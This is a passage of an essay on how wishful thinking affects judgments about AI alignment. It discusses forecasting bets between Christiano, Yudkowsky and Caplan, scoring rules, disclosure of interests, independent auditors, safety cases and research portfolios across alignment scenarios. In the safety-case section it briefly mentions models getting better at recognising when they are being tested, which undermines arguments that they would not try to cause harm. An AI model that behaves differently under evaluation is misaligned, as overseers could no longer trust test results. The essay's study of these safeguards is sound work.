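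Christiano and Yudkowsky made a commitment of this sort in 2022, on a question related to alignment. They disagreed about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps, which would leave less time to learn from the faults of weaker systems. Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he gave AI less than an 8% chance of being able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano also said in advance that if AI could do this, he might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

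AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Christiano had earlier estimated that this would multiply the odds of a sudden takeoff by about 2.3, close to the factor of 2 by which the result favoured Yudkowsky's forecast. Because both men had committed to their forecasts in advance, neither could easily dismiss the result afterwards. But this method settles disagreements slowly. In three years it produced one clear result, which shifted the odds by a factor of about two and concerned what AI can do, not what it would try to do.

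### Scores, bets and opponents

Forecasting tournaments usually score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If she says 40% because it sounds more impressive, her expected score is 0.20. She therefore does best by reporting what she believes, but wishful thinking may already have distorted that belief. Scoring can correct the distortion only if she can see from her record that her hopeful forecasts keep failing, so it helps mainly on topics where questions resolve often.

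In the laboratory, paying people to be accurate did little unless they could get better evidence by trying harder. Having to explain a forecast may help more. *Improving Lawyers' Judgment* cites a study in which college football fans became less overconfident about their own team when they had to justify their predictions to people whose loyalties they didn't know. Alignment researchers who write only for friends don't face the same pressure, because they already know their readers' loyalties.

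People who bet on their beliefs lose money if they're wrong, but someone who bets on extinction can't collect if she wins. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky got round this in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. Ignoring interest, that is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of extinction by then is above 50%. But Yudkowsky joked that he was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets, so the terms may not reveal much about his forecast. A public bet can also create a new motive for belief, because it gives each side another reason to want to be right.

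Opponents can instead work together. The 2023 collaboration between sceptics and worried forecasters left most of their disagreement in place, although each side learned to state the other's arguments well. A more successful example is Kahneman and Klein's 2009 paper on when to trust intuition. They came from rival schools, one known for exposing experts' mistakes and the other for admiring their skill, and they subtitled the paper "a failure to disagree". Herd suspects that knowing about bias helped them collaborate, but admits that this may be motivated reasoning on his part. Kahneman and Klein also had an advantage over people arguing about superintelligence, because they could compare professions whose records were already known.

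### Disclosure and outside evaluators

Institutions can limit the damage from motivated beliefs without changing anyone's mind. The mildest rule requires people to disclose their interests. For instance, a researcher who writes a safety report would state that she owns shares in the company that built the model. Readers can then decide how closely to check her work.

Disclosure can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The advisers may have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the listener had been warned. So disclosure works better for a reader who can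 check the evidence than for a politician who has only the expert's word.

One proposed safeguard is to have outside evaluators make the judgment instead of the company. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who come from independent organisations and work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see tests that a company chose not to publish, which outside readers of its report can't.

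How independent auditors are will depend on who picks and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this experimentally in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

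A second measurement could show that a Gujarat auditor was wrong, but nobody can yet check in the same way whether a model would stay honest once it was far more capable than people. Evaluators also have their own motives. They want to survive, and an organisation that sells tests for dangerous behaviour does better if people think such behaviour is common. Having several evaluators with different backers would help counter these motives, but it would not make the missing check possible.

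### Making the developer prove it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to make this argument before going ahead, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. If critics instead had to show that the system is dangerous, a developer who believed it was safe could go ahead whenever the evidence was unclear. For an AI model, the developer might argue that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. The last argument is about alignment, and it gets harder to support as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

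Writing out a safety case exposes each step of the argument to people who don't share the author's hopes. But the author still decides what to include, and safety cases have failed badly in other industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found the safety case full of errors. The people responsible had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The shuttle's earlier flights had similarly reassured NASA's managers.

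A model can also fail to meet a demanding burden of proof and still probably be safe. Suppose a regulator requires 99.9% confidence that a model won't cause a catastrophe, and the evidence supports 98%. The regulator should refuse permission, even though everyone involved thinks the model is probably safe. A newspaper might then report that experts had found it dangerous, and a pessimist might count the refusal as evidence that alignment is hard. Both would be confusing a rule about action with a forecast. Someone would make the same mistake by treating the radiation scientists' cautious advice on safety limits as a statement of what they believed.

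The rule is still useful because it makes a biased forecast matter less. If wishful thinking raises the engineer's confidence in the model from 98% to 98.7%, her company still can't release it. The company could do so only if she were wrong by much more or persuaded the regulator to lower the standard.

### Preparing for more than one answer

A research group can also plan for several levels of alignment difficulty instead of relying on one forecast, as Anthropic did in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). In its optimistic scenario, methods that already existed would be largely enough to align advanced AI. In an intermediate scenario, alignment would be achievable but take a great deal of scientific and engineering work. In a pessimistic scenario, nobody could reliably control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic said it would pursue a range of research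 that could help across these scenarios and try to learn which one was real.

An invented example shows how spreading the work protects against bias. Suppose 100 researchers can work on either an easy or a hard version of the problem, the two are equally likely, and progress on each rises with the square root of the number of people working on it. An even split gives the most expected progress. A director whose wishful thinking has raised her estimate for the easy version to 60% would assign 69 people to it, and the group would lose only about 2% of its expected progress. If she assigned everyone to the version she thought more likely, the group would lose 29%.

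The protection is weaker if she isn't willing to fund work on the hard version, or if one team's work speeds up dangerous AI. It is weakest in the pessimistic scenario. Anthropic wrote that its role there would be to provide evidence that safety methods can't prevent catastrophe and to raise the alarm, so that the world could stop developing dangerous AI. She can't settle this in advance like a research budget, because someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and the company's staff would lose a lot of money by deciding that it was. That decision would be harder to put off if outside evaluators had access to the same results and there were a written list of what would count.
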